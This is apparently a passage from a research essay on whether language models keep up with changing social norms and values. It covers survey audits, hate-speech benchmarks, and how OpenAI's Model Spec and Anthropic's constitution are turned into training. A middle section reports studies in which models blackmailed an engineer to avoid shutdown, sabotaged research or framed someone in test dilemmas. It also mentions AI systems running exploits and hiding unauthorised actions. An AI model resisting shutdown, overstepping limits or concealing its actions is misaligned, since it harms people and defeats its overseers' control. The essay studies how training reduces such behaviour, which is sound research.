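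The researchers asked six models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3, to predict the full distribution of answers for each year. They excluded the quarter of question–country combinations where a model's undated prediction was furthest from every survey, so that ignorance of a country would not count as a failure to track change. When the prompt named no year, the newest survey was the closest match in only 46% to 48% of cases. As with the lags on the map, these results should be compared with chance, because a prediction for a question asked in only two surveys would match the newer one half the time by luck.

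If a model can distinguish between two years, its prediction for each year should be closer to that year's survey than to the other year's. This happened in only 9% to 15% of the pairs where opinion had changed noticeably. In 80% to 87%, both predictions were closer to the same survey. Some models gave identical predictions for both years in more than half of these pairs.

Naming a year in the prompt improved between 20% and 44% of predictions, depending on the model, and made a similar share worse. It helped on average only when opinion had changed a lot and the year named was the older one. Naming the newer year did little, which agrees with the audit of the map. Saha and colleagues also found that models got the direction of large changes in opinion right in 82% to 94% of cases for family and life priorities, but in only about half for democracy and social inequality.

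Their data also show why tests built for facts can miss changes in norms. A factual test usually has one right answer for each date, so the researchers imitated one by treating the most common survey answer as correct. In 68% of the pairs where opinion had shifted, that answer was the same in both years. In Bangladesh, for example, the share who called army rule "very bad" fell from 70% in 1996 to 39% in 2018, but "very bad" was still the most common answer, so a model that had missed the change would have passed the test.

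### Everyday manners

Models do much better at estimating what Americans consider appropriate in everyday life. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average ratings from the 2023 American survey of everyday behaviour. The survey used a scale from 0 to 9 and covered 555 combinations of a behaviour and a situation, such as laughing at a job interview. GPT-4.5's estimates were off by 0.68 points on average, closer than any of the 555 participants' own ratings. Each of three later models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, was more accurate than at least 96% of the participants.

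The comparison favours the models, because they had to predict the average while the participants gave their own opinions. Someone who thinks belching is fine anywhere, but knows that others disagree, counts as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues argue, however, that people who rate appropriateness are largely reporting a shared standard. The same group then ran a fairer test in *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), where 320 people also had to estimate the averages. The six models still clearly beat the average person.

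This is good evidence against the idea that models can't learn manners because people seldom write them down. Still, some of the larger errors do seem to come from gaps in what people write. For example, participants rated reading in church at 6.4, but GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7. The researchers suggest that participants were thinking of hymns and scripture, which churchgoers routinely read together.

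However, the study provides little evidence about how well models keep up with change. Participants gave their ratings in January 2023, and all four models had training data from after that date, so the models were estimating norms from a period their data covered. Manners also change so slowly that a model with ten-year-old information would probably have scored nearly as well.

Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. When one of the four models in the first study rated a behaviour too low, the others usually did too, with correlations between their errors of 0.29 to 0.60. In the follow-up, averaging several models' estimates improved them very little. People's individual guesses were much worse than the models', but their errors differed, so averaging them helped a great deal. Combining people with models worked best of all. A second model's agreement is therefore weak confirmation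 of whether a norm has changed, because both models may be outdated in the same way if they learned from the same old advice columns.

The models estimate American manners well, but they are worse at estimating how manners differ between societies. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with the survey of everyday manners in 90 societies. The models' estimates varied between societies less than half as much as the real ratings did. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour, with average correlations of only 0.23 to 0.33. They did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more about cultural differences over behaviour that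 some find vulgar. Asking in the local language helped a little.

When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave estimates closest to their own estimates for the United States. For the fourth, the United States was second closest. A user in another country who doesn't say where they are may therefore get an answer that describes American manners. That answer would seem outdated if the country had recently moved away from American habits, and very modern if it was moving towards them.

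The same study contains the only test here of whether models can reproduce changes in everyday manners. The researchers asked models for estimates for the present and for twenty years earlier, then compared the difference with the change between the two global surveys in 26 societies. For GPT-5, the correlation between estimated and measured change was 0.24, but it fell to −0.08 without the scenarios about listening to music on headphones. GPT-5 had apparently picked up little beyond the growing acceptance of headphones. For GPT-5.4, the correlation was about zero. However, random error in the two surveys would lower any such correlation, especially when most of the real changes are small.

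Errors about the society probably affect a model's advice on manners more than errors about the year. The average error in the 90-society audit was between 0.68 and 0.93 points on a scale that spans five points, while ratings of behaviours changed by only about 0.2 points on average over twenty years. A perfectly current model would still make most of these errors if it couldn't distinguish between societies.

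### Hate speech and tests that go out of date

Developers often check a model's judgement of offensive language with a fixed set of examples. If ideas of what is offensive change, or people find new ways to express the same hostility, a model can keep its high score on the old examples while doing worse on new ones. Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested this with 20 language models in *Hatevolution*. Their examples include the British word "gammon", which used to mean only ham and became a political insult.

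Di Bonaventura and colleagues first tested models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 that people had labelled as hateful or not. For each year, they calculated an F1 score, which combines the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts that the model flags. GPT-4o did best overall, but its score on hateful posts fell from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022. Most of the other models also got worse at detecting hateful posts and better at recognising harmless ones. The researchers suggest that models rely too much on the older meanings of words, which are more common in their training data.

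Most of GPT-4o's decline has a simpler explanation, which is that the later posts included fewer hateful ones. The results of a weak model, FLAN-T5-small, make it possible to estimate how many. It apparently labelled every post as harmless. A model that does this has an F1 score on harmless posts of

2q / (1 + q),

where q is the share of posts that are harmless. FLAN-T5-small's score rose from 0.67 to 0.83, so q must have risen from about 50% to about 71%. F1 on hateful posts falls as they become rarer, because a larger share of the flagged posts are false alarms. If GPT-4o had kept exactly the same error rates, this alone would have lowered its score from 0.76 to 0.63. Only the remaining drop, from 0.63 to 0.60, could be due to changes in language or norms. The earlier comparison of old and new Twitter posts had a similar problem with the share of hateful examples.

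The second experiment is less open to this objection. The researchers took 341 sentences and replaced one word in each with a new expression with the same meaning, such as "doomscrolling". The right label stayed the same, so a robust model should have kept its answer. Six of the 20 models changed their answer in more than 10% of cases, and GPT-4o did so in 9%. New vocabulary can therefore change a model's answer even when the meaning stays the same. The experiment doesn't measure whether people's standards have changed, since both sentences in each pair were equally hateful or harmless by the same standard.

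Finally, they ranked the models on four established hate speech benchmarks and compared these rankings with those from their own two experiments. If the fixed benchmarks predicted performance on changing language, the rankings would be similar. The rank correlations were between −0.28 and −0.15 for the yearly posts and between −0.31 and 0.19 for the new words. With only 20 models, all of these are compatible with zero. The results give developers no reason to assume that models with high benchmark scores do better on changing language, though they don't show that such models do worse.

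### Old surveys, private values and no comparison with facts

All of these audits compare models with past surveys. The latest World Values Survey data date from 2017 in the United States and Argentina and from 2023 in India, and wave 8 had not come out when Saha and colleagues wrote in October 2026. A model that perfectly matched the 2017 American survey would therefore count as fully up to date, while one that had correctly learned about a later change would be marked down.

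The surveys also measure values more than norms. Respondents report how important God is to them, how happy they are and whether abortion is justifiable, but not what they expect of one another. Ratings of everyday behaviour are closer to norms, since people who rate the appropriateness of singing on a bus are partly reporting what others would accept. In every audit of values or manners, models had to estimate what people think. None tested which standard the models followed when giving advice, so the results concern models' knowledge of norms rather than their conduct.

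The audits' findings matter for proposals to use models in place of surveys. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) examines whether models can estimate what ordinary people consider reasonable, a standard courts apply in negligence, consent and contract cases. In nearly 10,000 simulated judgements, models reproduced the main patterns in how people judge such cases. The paper describes the risk of a "democratic lag", in which models reflect the views of past majorities, and recommends labelling each model with its training cutoff so that users can allow for later changes. The audits suggest that this label would often make a model seem more current than it is, because the attitudes it attributes to a country may predate its cutoff by years. The paper's other advice, to avoid relying on models where attitudes are changing quickly, seems safer.

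None of these audits tested the same models on dated facts, so they can't show that norms lag further behind than facts do. The closest factual result is Llama 2's lag of about three years, compared with 4.5 to 7.0 years for values, but the models and measures differ. Facts can have a new answer every year, whereas the surveys of values are usually five or more years apart, so the smallest measurable lag above zero is much larger for values.

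Researchers could add facts to the audit of values with little extra work. They could ask the same four models who led each of the 40 countries in the survey years, and score the answers in the same way. They could also ask about statistics that change gradually, such as the share of people who live in cities. If models understated those changes as much as they understate changes in values, the problem would be gradual change in general. If they got the statistics right, there would be much better evidence that values and norms are harder to keep current than facts.

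## Developers' reports: changing the norms a model acts on

A company can decide how its own model should behave. If it decides that its chatbot should treat a text message as a proper way to decline a wedding invitation, it can write that down the same day, without waiting for a survey or for new etiquette columns to outnumber the old ones on the web. It can't decide facts this way, and writing "Andy Burnham is prime minister" in a document in June 2026 would only have made its model wrong.

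One written principle can also cover many situations. A principle about when informality is acceptable could change a model's advice on weddings, dinners and job applications at once, while a list of new office-holders corrects only the entries on the list and whatever follows from them. In these two respects, a norm that a model acts on may be easier to update than a fact.

### A rulebook with dates

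OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI released a new version on October 29, 2026 because, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models increasingly face situations that their instructions don't address, so they need to understand people's intentions and values. The new version is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

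*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of the announcement, reports that one of the values, care, includes following "relevant social and professional norms", and that OpenAI added a default on this. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (KIberblick, 2026) reports from the Model Spec's changelog that OpenAI also removed most of its detailed style rules, so that style depends more on users' preferences.

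The Model Spec has an author, dated versions and a changelog. On Hart's account of informal rules, etiquette has no changelog. In the overview of the October 2025 version, which Naftiko's *OpenAI Model Spec* reproduces, OpenAI promised that the document would be "continuously updated based on feedback" and on lessons from serving users around the world.

Models' conduct lags behind a new version of the Spec. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec and is testing new ways to train them on it. But because the lag has a known starting date, anyone can take a rule that changed on October 29 and test each later model against it, which nobody can do for a norm that drifted.

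OpenAI handles differences between communities partly by letting other people change its rules. Constantin writes that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can alter, with firm limits only where people need protection. A wedding planner in the south of the invented country could therefore instruct the model to suggest letters, while one in the north left the default alone. Someone who knows the community would then make the update, using a sentence of instructions instead of a training run. A standing instruction likewise made Claude Sonnet 5.5 acknowledge other political views more often. Such instructions do little for someone who uses a general chatbot without mentioning where they live.

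The new version also bears on whether a model should anticipate social change. Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and quotes a warning against letting a model decide for itself what a person truly wants, or "what future society should choose". In OpenAI's view, a model that does this undermines human agency. A model may point out consequences that a user has overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made.

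If the same principle holds for manners, a model in 2026 shouldn't act on the 75% approval that the invented country may reach in 2036. This seems wise, because a model that had extrapolated American opinion on same-sex relations from 2022 would have been wrong within a year. It also means people have to decide when to change the model's standard.

### From a document to conduct

Anthropic's constitution does a similar job for Claude, although Mowshowitz sees OpenAI as relying on principles and rules of action and Anthropic as emphasising character and virtue. Either document affects a model only through training or instructions. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how Anthropic turns the text into behaviour.

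They were trying to fix a specific failure. In 2025 Anthropic had reported that models from several companies sometimes did outrageous things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers looked for training that would stop this, mostly by training Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 further. Their most efficient material was a set of conversations in which a user asks for advice. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by violating a norm or evading oversight, and the model gives a careful answer. They produced it as follows:

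1. They divided the constitution into short sections.
2. For each section they generated situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem, such as settling a copyright dispute about AI-generated content.
3. Claude drafted the user's message, then reviewed and improved it.
4. Claude wrote an answer, with an extra instruction encouraging it to follow the constitution.
5. Claude reread the conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit that section as closely as possible.

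The researchers then trained the model on the finished conversations. The last rewrite mattered most, reducing the model's misbehavior from 19% of the test dilemmas to about 1%.

None of these steps requires a human rater, so if Anthropic changed a section of the constitution, it could presumably use the same steps to generate new training examples quickly. The whole set was 3 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), or roughly two dozen novels, which is tiny compared with the data used in pretraining.

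Kutasov and colleagues also used a method closer to pretraining. They had models write documents about the constitution, in the style of ordinary web text, and stories about AIs that behave well. Training on these documents taught a model the constitution's contents better than training on the same information in chat form. The researchers suggest that models usually pick up knowledge from documents and mostly learn from chats how to use it.

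In principle, then, a developer can generate text that people haven't written yet, such as thousands of articles in which guests decline invitations by text message and nobody minds. But if those articles described the invented country in 2016, when 65% of adults did mind, the model would probably learn something false about the country as well as the new norm. Documents about how the model itself should behave avoid this problem, because the developer has the authority to make them true.

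The last stage is feedback, in which the model produces answers and training reinforces those that score well. Kutasov and colleagues checked whether this stage would erase the effect of the documents. It didn't, and the models trained on the documents stayed ahead. The researchers say that keeping the scores consistent with the constitution remains an unsolved problem. A scoring model trained on older judgements could reward behaviour that a developer had just removed from its principles.

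### How far the training carries over

A developer can't write an example for every situation, so rewriting principles is an efficient way to update norms only if the training carries over to situations that the examples don't cover. Kutasov and colleagues compared several kinds of training on three test dilemmas, which offered the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime:

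| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the test dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The second row is surprising because its examples closely resembled the test and all showed the right behaviour. Examples that also gave good reasons helped far more than those that showed only the behaviour. The advice conversations did as well as the largest set of similar dilemmas, using about a twenty-eighth of the text, even though the user, not the AI, is the one tempted in them.

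The researchers then ran a broader automated audit of situations unlike the test. Training on dilemmas similar to the test did not reduce misbehaviour there, while the model trained on advice did best overall. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in its released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer kind of training. Training on a large set of the documents and stories also cut one model's rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

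This is good evidence that a written principle can change conduct well beyond the examples, but the experiments didn't test changing a norm. They compared models with and without training on the constitution, not models trained on two conflicting versions of it. Blackmail and sabotage are also wrong by nearly everyone's standards, and a model can explain why. Much etiquette exists only because people expect it, which is how Bicchieri distinguishes social norms from moral principles. If the training carried over because of the reasons, a new rule about wedding invitations may carry over less well. A developer could supply a reason, such as that hosts mostly need a clear answer early, but that reason would have applied equally well in 2016.

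Kutasov and colleagues believe the original failure happened because a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining when safety training doesn't cover a situation. Pretraining material about AIs in dramatic situations includes a lot of science fiction. In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A model newly trained on a standard of manners might likewise return to the older standard whenever a request looked unlike its new training examples.

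Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher, whose team studies what happens inside models, was more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentioned incidents in which Claude and other AI systems carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

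The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious kind of training carried over poorly, and Lindsey's "often" allows for methods that do better. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that they don't know how their methods will scale, and the models they tested were already old by the time Lindsey wrote. On the other hand, Lindsey's remark is a general judgement in a statement of research plans, so it carries less weight than an experiment on the same question would. At the least, a developer can't assume that a model has adopted a principle because it can recite it. Kutasov and colleagues found that even Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what it thinks itself.

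Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents search for training methods that would reduce ten known failures, such as deception and flattering users. Each attempt trained a model for about half an hour on a single specialised chip. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't trained against, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

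Every one of those failures had a public benchmark, so the agents always had a score to improve. A norm that has just changed has no benchmark, and to write one, someone would first need to know the new right answers.

### How feedback data ages

Human ratings record what particular people preferred at a particular time. The reward model trained on these ratings cannot adjust for how old they are, as the formula in the first section shows.

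Suppose a company in the invented country asks people to choose between two replies to a user who can't attend a wedding. One drafts a text message and the other suggests a letter. If the raters think like the rest of the population, 45% prefer the text message in 2021 and 55% in 2026. According to the formula, the difference between the two scores is

r(text) − r(letter) = ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the share of raters who prefer the text message. With the 2021 ratings the difference is −0.20, and with the 2026 ratings it is +0.20. Developers train the language model to produce answers that score well, so even this small difference could lead it to suggest letters to nearly everyone, although almost half of the raters disagreed.

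Adding some recent ratings may not help. If a quarter of the ratings date from 2026 and the rest from 2021, p is 47.5% and the letter still scores higher. The text message scores higher only when more than half of the ratings are new. The company could instead reverse the preference by rewriting a principle in one sentence, as long as the old ratings didn't then undo the change.

When Burnham replaced Starmer, a developer could search its data for answers that named Starmer as prime minister and remove them. The company can't search for mistakes in its 2021 ratings of wedding replies, because those raters really did prefer a letter. The ratings stopped being representative at some point in 2023, but no event marked the change for the company to notice.

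Anthropic has described a case in which feedback data became inadequate for another reason. When it trained the Claude 4 models, the great majority of its data for teaching good behaviour came from ordinary chats without tool use. Kutasov and colleagues write that this had been enough while people mostly chatted with the models, but not once the models were acting on their own. When the researchers chose training examples using scores from the model that rated answers, the results were even worse than the 15% in the table. They attributed this to the scoring model, which they thought was poor at judging what is appropriate when a model acts on its own.

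This case shows that feedback data can become inadequate without any sign in the data itself. Anthropic found the problem because it had started to assess its models' alignment during training. The case doesn't show how quickly changing norms make such data inadequate, because what had changed was how the models were used, not people's standards.

To measure the effect of changing norms, a developer could show the same pairs of answers to comparable groups of raters several years apart. With about 200 raters each time, a shift of ten percentage points on one pair would exceed the margin of error. Paying that many raters is cheap for a single topic, such as wedding invitations, but not for everything in a large set of ratings. A developer could instead have a model check old ratings against the current written principles and discard those that conflict. The remaining ratings would then be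 as current as the principles.

### When the rule is to follow the norm

Some principles can be checked without surveying the public. For example, Anthropic wants Claude to give answers of similar quality to requests from opposite political sides. But a principle that the model should follow relevant social norms requires it to infer what those norms are, and it learned about them largely from old text. A model could follow this principle perfectly and still give outdated advice. In the audits that compared current models with surveys of people, Claude and GPT were closer to an earlier survey than to the latest one in most countries.

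The training material has the same gap. Kutasov and colleagues used extra instructions to generate better examples, and one told the model to operate "within established societal rules and norms". The instruction didn't list any norms, so the model had to rely on its own idea of what was established. That makes no difference for a stable norm, such as the one against blackmail, but in examples about weddings the model might apply the manners of 2016 and then learn them again from its own answers.

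A developer could avoid this by writing the specific norms into its principles, but it would then need a current figure for each norm in each community, the same requirement that made norms hard to update. OpenAI has instead chosen fewer detailed rules and more reliance on judgement. A document like that needs less revision, but it makes the model's conduct depend more on how much the model knows about the people it is dealing with.

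Someone also has to decide which changes to adopt, and people can dispute a change even when its date and author are known. The passages OpenAI removed in October included sections on loving humanity and being curious, which the company described as retiring style guidance. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity isn't a matter of style, and would have given it more prominence. Both agree on what changed and when, but they disagree about whether the change was to style or to values.

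OpenAI invites such disagreement. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), it says it hopes more people will "help shape" AI, and in October it asked the public what people disagreed with in the new version's balance. The responses give the company more information about what people want, but those who comment on a company's rulebook are unlikely to be typical of its models' users. Even from a perfect sample in the invented country, the company would learn only that opinion is split 55 to 45.

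Clear examples could help a model handle divided opinion of this kind. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have answers too obvious to teach a model, or a reader, what to do in a difficult case. A changing norm is a difficult case. An example could have the model draft the text message and add that some hosts still prefer a letter, so the user should consider who is getting married. That advice is sensible whether approval is 45% or 55%, so the company wouldn't need to know exactly when the majority changed. At 95% approval, the warning would be out of date, and someone would have to notice and remove it.
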